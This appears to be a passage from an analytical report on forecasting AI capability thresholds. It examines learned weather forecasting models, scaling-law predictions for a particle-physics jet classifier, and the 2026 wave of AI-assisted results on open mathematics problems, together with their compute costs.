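Meteorologists can check a weather forecast within days and compare every new method with the best physics-based forecast. That comparison gives learned weather models a threshold of usefulness that was set long before they existed. Forecast errors shrink gradually, so weather forecasting is a good field in which to look for a tool that became useful without a sudden jump in ability like those in language models. Particle physics offers a stricter test of a narrower question, whether a scaling law fitted to small training runs can predict the results of large ones.

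### Stepping the atmosphere forward

Physics-based and learned forecasts both usually start from an analysis, which is an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes its analysis by combining satellite, aircraft and ground observations with a short-range forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of fluid motion and heat at each point, in time steps of a few minutes. Halving the horizontal grid spacing takes about eight times the compute, because there are four times as many points and the time steps must be half as long. More compute makes such a model more accurate, but the model cannot learn directly from past weather.

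A learned model is a neural network trained on a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather from old observations and a modern physics-based model. Most developers use ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, describe a typical set-up. Each hourly snapshot $\mathbf{u}_t$ holds 71 variables at every point of a 721 by 1,440 grid, or about 74 million numbers. The network $F_\theta$ learns to predict the snapshot six hours later:

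$$\mathbf{u}_{t+6\text{h}} = F_\theta(\mathbf{u}_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and the training loss is the squared error of the prediction. For a ten-day forecast, the model takes its own output as the next input 40 times, so its errors accumulate.

Squared error also rewards blurred forecasts. Suppose that 10 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, each equally likely. A forecast that picks one town has an expected squared error of 100, since half the time it is wrong by 10 mm in both places. Forecasting 5 mm for each town gives an error of 50 every time, although that weather will never occur. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, note that the first generation of learned models tended to produce overly smooth forecasts.

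### From first models to daily forecasts

Researchers at ECMWF and elsewhere began exploring machine-learned global forecasts in 2018. In February 2022 Ryan Keisler presented a model that was competitive with GFS, the main American physics-based model. That month NVIDIA also presented FourCastNet, which came close to the accuracy of physics-based models and ran about 10,000 times faster than ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS. Huawei followed in November with *Pangu-Weather* (2022), which predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones more accurately than the IFS.

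Google DeepMind's GraphCast appeared a month later. *GraphCast* (2022) compares the model with the most accurate physics-based single forecast on 1,380 targets, such as temperature at one height five days ahead. The model was significantly better on 90 percent of them. Subramanian and colleagues used the published code to estimate its training compute at about $10^{21}$ FLOP, a third of what AlphaFold 2's final run used.

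A single forecast does not show how uncertain it is, so weather services also run ensembles, which are sets of slightly different forecasts. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) presented a learned ensemble that was more accurate than ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on 97.4 percent of 1,320 targets. GenCast builds each 12-hour step by gradually removing noise from a random field. Different noise leads to different plausible weather, so its forecasts tend to be less blurred. The comparison with ENS is complicated because, according to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), GenCast was checked against ERA5, but ENS was checked against the starting states of ECMWF's operational forecasts.

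ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, alongside the IFS on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20 percent on many measures and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. An ensemble of 51 learned forecasts followed in July, and version 2 in May 2026. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the current ensemble model trained for about a week on 32 GPUs. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, measured an AIFS model running at $3.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP a second on similar chips. At that rate per GPU, the training used about $7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, slightly less than GraphCast used.

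The US weather agency NOAA introduced learned models in December 2025. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the single-forecast model, AIGFS, as a fine-tuned Google DeepMind model. *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (insideHPC, 2025) reports that AIGFS forecasts are comparable to those of the physics-based GFS, and that the learned ensemble extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours. A hybrid of the learned and physics-based ensembles beats both, so the physics-based forecasts contain information that the learned ones lack.

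An AIGFS forecast uses 0.3 percent of the computing resources of a GFS forecast, although TechSpot notes that this excludes training. If each step of AIGFS takes as much compute as a step of GraphCast, training GraphCast took as much compute as 560,000 AIGFS forecasts, or about 1,700 GFS forecasts. GFS runs four times a day, so by this rough measure, replacing it with AIGFS would take about 14 months to save as much compute as the training used.

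### What set the date

Learned models went from matching GFS to beating the best physics-based forecast in only ten months. But each target has its own threshold, and the models reached these one after another in small steps, with nothing in the record to suggest a sudden change in what they could do. At the end of 2022 GraphCast still had no significant lead on a tenth of its targets. ECMWF's learned models did not forecast ocean waves until 2026. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the wave height errors of these forecasts were about 10 percent below those of the IFS.

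Compute did not determine when machine learning first beat physics-based weather forecasts. Subramanian and colleagues trained a fairly plain Transformer with 115 million parameters that beat ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast on the variables they compared. By the six-FLOP rule, its training took about $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, and GPT-3 had used about 15,000 times as much in 2020. A larger version matched GraphCast after about six hours of training on 32 GPUs, using $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP before the final adjustment for longer forecasts.

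No particular design seems to have been essential either, since Pangu-Weather is a Transformer and GraphCast is a graph network, and they appeared within weeks of each other. The ERA5 data were necessary, but they had been available since 2016. The most likely explanation is that few well-funded groups had seriously tried to replace the whole physics-based model, which would make this partly a threshold of the third kind described in the first section, a first attempt. But the low compute figures come from 2026, when researchers knew much more about training such models, and somebody in 2018 would have needed more compute.

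Learned models also depend heavily on physics-based ones. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan note that the vast majority use ERA5 and IFS analyses for their training data and starting conditions. When ECMWF changed how it produces its analyses, near-surface temperature errors in the first version of AIFS rose by up to 20 percent, and Clare and colleagues had to retrain the model on the new analyses. ECMWF is now testing a system that forecasts directly from observations.

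ECMWF published a ten-year plan for machine learning in 2021, so its researchers expected the methods to matter, but they had no scaling law for weather models from which to calculate the date of the crossing. The first clear warning came with the models of February 2022, less than a year before the crossing.

### Scaling curves for weather models

Systematic scaling studies did not appear until 2026. Subramanian and colleagues trained models with 0.7 million to 457 million parameters, using between $6 \times 10^{16}$ and $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, and loss fell predictably across that range. They then extended the curve to $3 \times 10^{20}$ and $2.25 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and trained one model at each budget, but both models did worse than predicted.

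The probable cause is a shortage of weather data. The larger of these runs went through the same 38 years of data about 14 times, and the gap widened between the model's performance on those years and on a year it had not seen. In the fitted law, the optimal number of training examples grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.431}$. Doubling the length of the record would therefore support only about five times as much compute for the same amount of repetition, and the compute used to train the leading language models grows by that much in a year. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) announces a successor to ERA5 with more than 75 years of data, but the first parts will not appear until late 2027.

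The curves also differ between designs. Yu and colleagues trained five designs on the same data and found that processing ten times as many examples divided the loss by 3.2 for Microsoft's Aurora and by 2.3 for GraphCast. GraphCast had the lowest loss after 30 terabytes of data, but Aurora had the lowest after 100. A developer who compared them only at 30 terabytes would have chosen the wrong design for a large run. Even then, the choice depends on the variable, since Aurora was better at predicting wind near the ground and GraphCast at predicting temperature.

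These studies fit their curves to the loss after a single six-hour step, but most users want forecasts for several days ahead. Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, ran models from the same family as Subramanian's out to ten days. Extra compute reduced error by a smaller proportion at long range than at short range. The average over all 71 variables also hid failures. For north–south winds near the ground, for example, the amount of training data predicted error poorly beyond about a week.

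A lower error does not always mean a better forecast. When Subramanian and colleagues trained a model on four steps at a time, its error fell partly because it smoothed away fine detail. A different loss function kept the detail and left the error almost unchanged. Clare and colleagues corrected the strength of rising and sinking air in AIFS without directly improving its verification scores. These changes may matter to storm forecasters, but a scaling law for squared error would not predict them.

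### Predicting loss in particle physics

When protons collide at high energy, the quarks and gluons that emerge turn into sprays of particles called jets. Physicists have to work out what started each jet, because the interesting ones are rare. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained a Transformer called ParticleViT to sort about a billion jets into 210 classes, with almost no physics built into its design.

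They fitted a scaling law, with separate terms for model size and amount of data, to 136 small runs of up to $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. They then trained five larger models with up to 113 times more compute and compared each model's loss with the law's prediction. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on two standard tasks, picking out jets from top quarks and telling quark jets from gluon jets. The last two columns of the table give background rejection. A value of 600 means the model accepts one in every 600 unwanted jets when set to accept half of the wanted ones.

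| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Rejection, top quarks | Rejection, quark or gluon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | 616 | 42.8 |
| 35 million | $3.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | 606 | 43.0 |
| 67 million | $5.7 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | 618 | 43.2 |
| 126 million | $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | 631 | 43.4 |
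| 397 million | $3.4 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | 651 | 43.5 |

Every prediction is within 0.7 percent of the measured loss. The fit used none of the five models, so these are real forecasts, and they succeeded over a much longer extrapolation than the weather forecasts that failed. Data supply probably explains much of the difference, since the large ParticleViT runs went through their billion jets fewer than three times.

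One percent is a less demanding standard than it sounds, because the loss fell by only 3.5 percent across the five models while compute rose 24-fold. For the largest models in the table, a one percent error in the loss corresponds to roughly a fourfold error in the compute needed to reach it. Most of the actual errors were much smaller, and for the largest model the law was wrong about compute by a factor of only about 1.3. The fit also doesn't determine whether the loss floor is zero or as high as 0.2, which made little difference here but could make a much longer extrapolation badly wrong.

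### What a lower loss is worth to a physicist

Uslu and colleagues went further than most scaling studies by checking whether loss tracks background rejection, a measure physicists use. Across 141 models of all sizes, those with lower loss generally had higher background rejection on both tasks. The relation is looser among the five large models. Between the first two, top-quark rejection dipped from 616 to 606 even though the loss fell, a difference small enough to be chance. Accuracy barely changed, at about 94.3 percent for top quarks and 84.4 percent for quarks and gluons.

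What would a physicist gain from the largest model? Suppose an experiment records $S$ jets from a new process among $B$ background jets, and the classifier keeps a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the first and one in $R$ of the second. If random fluctuation in the background is the only source of error, the strength of the signal in standard deviations is about

$$Z = \frac{\varepsilon S}{\sqrt{B/R}} = \varepsilon S \sqrt{\frac{R}{B}}$$

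Raising $R$ from 616 to 651 increases $Z$ by 2.8 percent, as much as collecting 5.7 percent more collisions would. Particle physicists conventionally claim a discovery at five standard deviations. This gain would lift a signal at 4.9 to 5.04, enough for a discovery, while a signal at 3 would remain a hint. The classifier's gain is smooth and fairly predictable, but whether it makes a discovery possible depends on the signal's existing strength, which the scaling law cannot predict for an unknown particle.

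Model design also matters, and it matters most for the rarest jets. OmniLearned, which has knowledge of physics built in and was trained on the same jets, reached a top-quark rejection of 656 with 58 million parameters, about the same as ParticleViT reached with 397 million. When the classifiers were set to accept only 30 percent of top-quark jets, the largest OmniLearned model rejected background 16 percent better than the largest ParticleViT.

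Both test tasks also resemble categories that ParticleViT was trained on. Uslu and colleagues caution that their result does not show that loss predicts performance on arbitrary new physics questions, and that anyone with a new task must first check that loss correlates with success on it. That check requires models that can already do the task to some degree, so the method is much better at forecasting improvement in an existing ability than the arrival of a new one.

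## Research mathematics in 2025 and 2026

The particle physicists could forecast better classifiers because their small models already sorted jets well, but forecasters in mathematics had much less to extrapolate from. At the start of 2026, AI systems had solved only a handful of open problems (questions mathematicians have posed but not answered), none of them hard. By December, AI had helped settle about a third of the open problems that mathematicians write about most.

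### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Olympiad problems are difficult, but they have known solutions that draw on a limited set of techniques. In Epoch AI's early 2026 interview *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician, judged that the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as an easy or medium-difficulty olympiad problem. He expected models to resolve "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year, meaning ones that somebody had stated in print and spent a few hours on. He thought existing models could already resolve some of these, perhaps once in a million attempts.

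Around the same time, OpenAI gave First Proof, a set of research-level problems, to a model that was still in training. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts.

The larger results began in May, when a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart (Shein, 2026, *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*). Two more conjectures, one 30 years old and the other 153, were resolved in late July, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems, including the densest packing of spheres in high dimensions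 and the hardness of a lattice problem that matters to cryptography.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems then still open, each with a $1 million prize (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that it can, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force pushing it is smooth. In the solution, a vortex spirals inward, thinning and speeding up, while its total energy stays finite. The hard part was making several terms in the equations grow without bound but still cancel so precisely that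 the outside force remains smooth.

Four weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63 percent of the problems and solve special cases of another 27 percent. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) highlights two of the results. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. The other is a way to multiply two $n$ by $n$ matrices in about $n^{2.25}$ steps, where the best earlier methods needed about $n^{2.37}$.

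One of the October papers concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2. The paper proved that none exceeds 7/8, so the number of primes below $x$ differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. The full hypothesis would lower the exponent to about 1/2. For $x = 10^{24}$, the first bound is about $10^{21}$ and the second about $10^{12}$. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, wrote that nobody had imagined anyone would prove the weaker result without also proving the full one.

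Forty-five days later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis while working with internal versions of the company's Claude models.

### Measuring the jump

Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, compared this run of results with those of the previous half-century. He ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematics papers mention them, then counted the problems at each level of the ranking that mathematicians or AI systems had resolved.

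| Rank | Yearly rate per problem, 1975–2025 | Yearly rate per problem since May 2026 | Number resolved, 1975–2025 | Number resolved since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0% | 95% | 5 | 5 |
| 11–30 | 1.0% | 38% | 10 | 4 |
| 31–100 | 1.1% | 62% | 39 | 23 |
| 101–300 | 1.3% | 60% | 123 | 63 |

In six months, 32 of the top 100 problems were solved. At the historical rate of about 1 percent a year, the expected number was half a problem. The previous record for a full year was four, in 1984 and again in 2008. Depending on their rank, problems were solved between 39 and 96 times as fast as before.

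The table does not show AI systems solving the problems few people had tried first and the famous ones last, as we would expect if they had progressed slowly through levels of difficulty. This is weaker evidence against slow progress than it looks, because mathematicians' success rate hardly depends on rank either, so rank may measure fame much better than difficulty. The laboratories also targeted famous problems, which could explain why five of the top ten were solved.

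Test scores rose less abruptly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 48 very hard problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13 percent of them in a single run, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro later raised the record from 19 to 31 percent. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI has access to and 10 of the 20 it had not seen, so leaked answers do not explain the gain. A count of solved open problems, by contrast, stays at zero until a complete proof exists. This kind of all-or-nothing scoring makes smooth progress in language models look sudden.

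The way the results were published also made the change look more sudden. Papers from the October release that Aaronson links to are dated from 23 September to 5 October, so OpenAI published about two weeks of results on one day. Some problems were also solved when they were because somebody finally funded a serious attempt. OpenAI started work on the Millennium Prize Problems on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of them.

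The rumour turned out to concern Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they had been working on related problems for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They showed that the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Two experts with existing tools had come within a step of the September result before the new model existed, which suggests a steep but continuous rise in capability more than a sudden jump. It also makes the human contribution harder to isolate. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's full solution followed a method similar to the pair's, although its solution of the Euler problem did not, and OpenAI denies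 having seen their work.

### What mathematicians expected

The October release surprised experts. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens said he had thought the new bound on the zeta function's zeros was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques, and two papers that use it, in solutions to two problems he considered as far apart as possible.

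Litt's forecast of mildly interesting conjectures within a year came true but was far too modest. He had said models were "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory, yet the most famous results of the autumn were in number theory. He also thought the main obstacle was long tasks, since no model could do anything that takes a person six months. If he was right, progress in mathematics should have followed once models could sustain longer work, and the order of events is consistent with this.

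In the same interview, Epoch AI's researchers suggested that models would solve nearly all of FrontierMath by the end of the following year, but there is no rule for converting a FrontierMath score into open problems solved. Litt describes how computational number theorists predict when some open problems will be solved. For a problem such as writing a particular whole number as the sum of three cubes, they estimate how much searching it needs and use the trend in computer speed to predict the year of its solution. He calls these predictions reasonably accurate. They work because the method is fixed, so the problem has a definite compute threshold. When a proof requires a new idea, nobody knows in advance how much searching it will take.

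### The compute behind a proof

Training compute for the models behind these results is secret, but the laboratories have released some figures on inference, from which Binder estimated the compute used for individual problems. He stresses that his estimates are highly uncertain. Lean, which appears in the table, is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

| Work | Problems with data | Mean (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) | Mean cost |
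|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a problem | 9 | $2.7 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ to $8.0 \times 10^{19}$ | $110 |
| Writing the proof in Lean | 49 | $2.3 \times 10^{20}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ to $2.0 \times 10^{21}$ | $940 |
| Solving Navier–Stokes | 1 | $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ | | $2.7 million |

The Navier–Stokes solution took about 24,000 times as much compute as the average of the nine:

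$$\frac{6.5 \times 10^{23}}{2.7 \times 10^{19}} \approx 24{,}000$$

An average solution used less than 1 percent as much compute as AlphaFold 2's final training run. The Navier–Stokes solution used about twice GPT-3's training compute, but only about a thousandth of Grok 4's.

In the larger effort, according to OpenAI, about 10,000 agents worked at the same time in the group that succeeded. Each agent was a copy of the model that could use tools and exchange messages. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent. Dividing Binder's estimate by the token count gives $5 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per token. At that rate, an average solution took 5.4 million tokens, less than half the average for a Navier–Stokes agent.

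The Euler problem took an intermediate amount of compute. Nearly 100 agents worked on the version without an outside force for about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with at most 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. If each agent-hour used the same compute on both problems, the Euler solution took roughly $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, about 140 times the average for Binder's nine problems.

To compare this compute with human work, Binder assumes a solution would take a mathematician at least as long as an average paper, which he puts at 0.37 years of full-time research. At 2,000 working hours a year, $2.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP comes to about $10^{13}$ FLOP per second of human work. In an earlier analysis, he found that AI systems typically use about $3 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per second of human work on tasks they can do. By this measure, research mathematics takes only about three times as much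 compute as other work, and less than that if the problems would have taken people years.

### Counting the failures

All these figures are for successful attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average October result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription service. Leech and colleagues estimate this at very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, which agrees with the calculation above. But according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published results on only 372, or 9 percent.

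Let $S$ be the number of successes and $F$ the number of failures, with average costs $c_s$ and $c_f$. The full cost of one success is

$$c = c_s + \frac{F}{S}\,c_f$$

With 372 successes and 3,628 failures, $F/S$ is about 9.8. If failed attempts also took three hours each, each result took 32 hours of Pro compute instead of three. Failures probably took longer, since a successful attempt can stop when the model finds a proof, while a failed one continues until its budget runs out. If failures ran for ten hours each, the compute per result rises to about 100 hours. Counting only complete solutions means dividing the total compute by 234 instead of 372.

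OpenAI did not say how many attempts it made for the August results, as Willison (2026) pointed out at the time in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company put the cost of the tokens needed for the solutions at roughly $2,000. Its wording suggests that this is the total for all ten, which would be about $200 per problem. According to a rumour relayed by the mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026), the team tried about 500 problems. If so, and if each failure cost as much as a success, each solution cost about $10,000. The rumour may be wrong, but the fiftyfold difference shows how much the number of attempts can affect the estimate.

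A success rate also depends on which problems the developer chose. Leech and colleagues contrast October's 9 percent with 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A model therefore has no single success rate for "open problems", and without the full list of failures, nobody can say which kinds of problem it still cannot solve.

### From a threshold to a curve

Extra compute per prediction improved AlphaFold 2's accuracy very little, so it made sense to describe the system by its training compute alone. But in mathematics, the same model can solve one problem for $110 and another for $2.7 million. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares training compute to an employee's years of education and inference compute to the time the employee has for each task.

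MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates the rate of exchange between the two. Matching a model while using ten times less training compute requires about $10^{1.4}$, or 25, times more inference compute. For a task of fixed difficulty, this gives

$$C_{\text{train}}^{\,1.4} \times C_{\text{inf}} = K$$

where $C_{\text{train}}$ is training compute, $C_{\text{inf}}$ is inference compute per task, and $K$ is larger for harder tasks. The threshold is now a curve. Suppose that a model trained with $10^{27}$ FLOP can solve some problem with $10^{19}$ FLOP of inference. A model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP would need $2.5 \times 10^{20}$, and one trained with $10^{25}$ would need $6.3 \times 10^{21}$. Read the other way, the 24,000-fold gap between Navier–Stokes and an average problem is worth a factor of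 about 1,300 in training compute. A date forecast based on the largest training run alone could therefore be years too late for a problem famous enough to attract a large inference budget.

The curve also shows how a developer would divide a budget between the two. If a model has to solve $n$ problems of equal difficulty, the total cost is $C_{\text{train}} + n\,C_{\text{inf}}$, and it is lowest when

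$$n\,C_{\text{inf}} = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{1.4} \approx 0.7\,C_{\text{train}}$$

For a training run of Grok 4's size, this is about $3.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, enough for about 550 efforts as large as the one on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion tokens, or $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, on all the problems they tried that week. So if mathematics were the only purpose of such a model, its developer should have trained a smaller one and run it for longer on each problem. But companies train these models mainly for other work, and their mathematical skill is, as Binder puts it, largely a side effect.

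Inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point. MIRI found that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens for models from every period it examined, so below a certain amount of training compute, no amount of inference is enough to reach a given capability. The amount of inference needed to make up for less training also varies between tasks. Larger models gain more from each extra token on long, hard tasks, so this amount is probably higher in research mathematics than the average figure implies. But the number of tokens that models can use productively has grown over time.

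### Thinking for longer than in training

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) offers an explanation for why the gains from inference stop and why the stopping point has moved. It distinguishes between models by how they behave when given more compute than they used in training. Current reasoning models learn to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A model that never wrote more than 100,000 tokens on a task during training may make good use of 100,000 tokens afterwards but gain nothing from a million. Tillman thinks the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, were like this. Other models keep improving at a million or a billion tokens, an ability he calls compute extrapolation.

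His definition sets a reference level $N$, chosen so that 99 percent of training compute goes to tasks that each use no more than $N$ FLOP. This keeps one unusually large training task from changing the result. The ceiling of compute extrapolation is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. The slope, $p$, measures how well the earlier trend holds up past $N$:

$$\text{performance}(C) = f(N) + p\,\big[f(C) - f(N)\big]$$

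Here $f$ is the curve fitted to performance below $N$. Suppose a model's success rate rises by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute and reaches 40 percent at $N$. The trend predicts 60 percent at $100N$. If the model reaches 50 percent there, $p$ is 0.5, and if it stays at 40 percent, $p$ is 0.

The Navier–Stokes effort almost certainly went past $N$. If the model's training run was the size of Grok 4's, 1 percent of it would cover only seven or eight tasks this large, and OpenAI is unlikely to have trained the model on more of them than that. The success is also hard to explain by repeated attempts alone. Litt had pictured extra inference as a model "just trying more and more things", with no improvement in the ideas. Spending 24,000 times the usual compute on independent attempts would give a 63 percent chance of solving a problem that one ordinary attempt has a 1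 in 24,000 chance of solving. OpenAI's agents worked more efficiently than that by building on the Euler solution and on one another's partial results.

People also helped the agents. After the Euler problem was solved, OpenAI staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. During the effort, they also switched to a version of the model with more training. Tillman's slope compares the same method at different budgets. The method changed during this run, so the run can't be used to estimate the slope or the ceiling.

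Tillman believes that laboratories began to master compute extrapolation only in the past year. Outsiders can seldom tell whether he is right, because they don't know $N$. If he is, a test at an ordinary compute budget can miss abilities that appear when a model uses thousands of times more compute on one question. That would be a serious problem for anyone checking a new model for dangerous skills.

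### What changed in 2026

Larger training runs alone are an unlikely explanation. At fivefold growth a year, the leading runs would have slightly more than doubled in size in the six months between Litt's interview and the August results. That increase could have greatly improved a model's performance if performance rises steeply with scale in that range, but nothing in the public record shows that it did.

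Reinforcement learning fits the timing better. In it, a model attempts problems, a program grades the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* noted in 2025 that compute for this stage was growing tenfold every few months. It predicted that if this continued, compute for the stage would catch up with total training compute in perhaps a year, and its growth would then slow to the general pace of about fourfold a year. A forecaster who tracked only total FLOP would have missed a very large increase in the part of training that matters most to mathematics. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the benefit of reasoning training as the increase in ordinary training compute that would have had the same effect. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that equivalent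 increase was four times as large on contest mathematics as on a test of general science.

More inference compute explains Navier–Stokes but not most of the other results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent, though OpenAI has said that the zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure. One agent could do so much more with a few million tokens than before, plausibly because it had become better at noticing its own mistakes. If a model gets each step of a 100-step proof right 95 percent of the time, learning to repair nine out of ten errors raises its chance of a complete proof from 0.6 to 61 percent.

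Easy checking probably mattered most during training, where it supplied the grades. Its role in the search for proofs is less clear. In both August and September, models wrote the Lean versions after they had found the arguments. All else equal, a search that depended on easy checking would also favour counterexamples, which can often be tested directly. Yet explicit counterexamples make up only a fifth of the AI results in Binder's top 300, compared with a quarter of the problems that people resolved over the last decade. Leech and colleagues count 78 such counterexamples among October's 372 results, or 21 percent.

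The best explanation at present is reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade, which made models reliable over much longer arguments and better able to use extra inference. Testing this would require running models from early 2026 with the October budgets, and running the October model with less reinforcement learning. Only the laboratories can do the second experiment, and they have not published the information outsiders would need for a substitute. OpenAI released prompts for only ten of the October results, with summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. The training compute, the share of it used for reinforcement learning, the largest tasks in training and the compute spent on failures remain undisclosed.

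### Why laboratory sciences lack this kind of checking

A mathematician can accept a proof in Lean without trusting the system that wrote it. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, but this can be quick. The statement of the new bound on the zeta function's zeros takes nine lines and uses a standard definition from Lean's main library. Translating the proof is the expensive part. In Binder's data, writing a proof in Lean takes on average about nine times as much compute as finding a solution, although the two averages cover different sets of problems. At $940, the translation still costs far less than months of an expert referee's time.

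By October, 42 percent of OpenAI's 372 results had complete Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days of the release. Computers can grade only a small share of the problems people have posed. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems, of which 1,939, or 3 percent, have a statement in Lean.

A checked proof can also be very hard to learn from. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the paper proving the conjecture was impossible to read without AI help. Mathematicians can use such a theorem immediately, but they must then work out why it is true.

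In a laboratory, checking an answer means running an experiment. Measuring a protein structure costs roughly $100,000. If each test cost that much and one candidate answer in eleven were right, as in October, a laboratory would spend about $1.1 million on tests for each success. Reinforcement learning would be harder still, because grading a million attempts would take 19 years with 1,000 week-long experiments running at a time. The aftermath of AlphaFold 2 showed that experiments can be the bottleneck even when AI speeds up only one step.

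In some sciences, researchers can grade a model's answers against existing measurements. They used the Protein Data Bank for AlphaFold 2 and decades of weather records for GraphCast. But archives only cover questions that past experiments answered. A model trained this way may become very good at predicting more results of the same kind, but a biologist who asks it what an unstudied gene does will still have to run the experiment.

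## Estimating the requirement from brains and evolution

Researchers could add up the compute used for AlphaFold 2 and the Navier–Stokes proof once the work was done. Nobody can do that yet for transformative AI, so forecasters start from an anchor, a known quantity that might resemble the unknown one. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to produce such a brain, which could mean the computation in a single childhood or in all of animal evolution. Her six estimates have medians from $10^{28}$ to $10^{41}$ FLOP.

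All six estimates are for a single model, trained with 2020 algorithms, that could speed up world economic growth about tenfold. Cotra treated later algorithmic progress as a separate input that lowers the requirement each year.

### How much a brain computes

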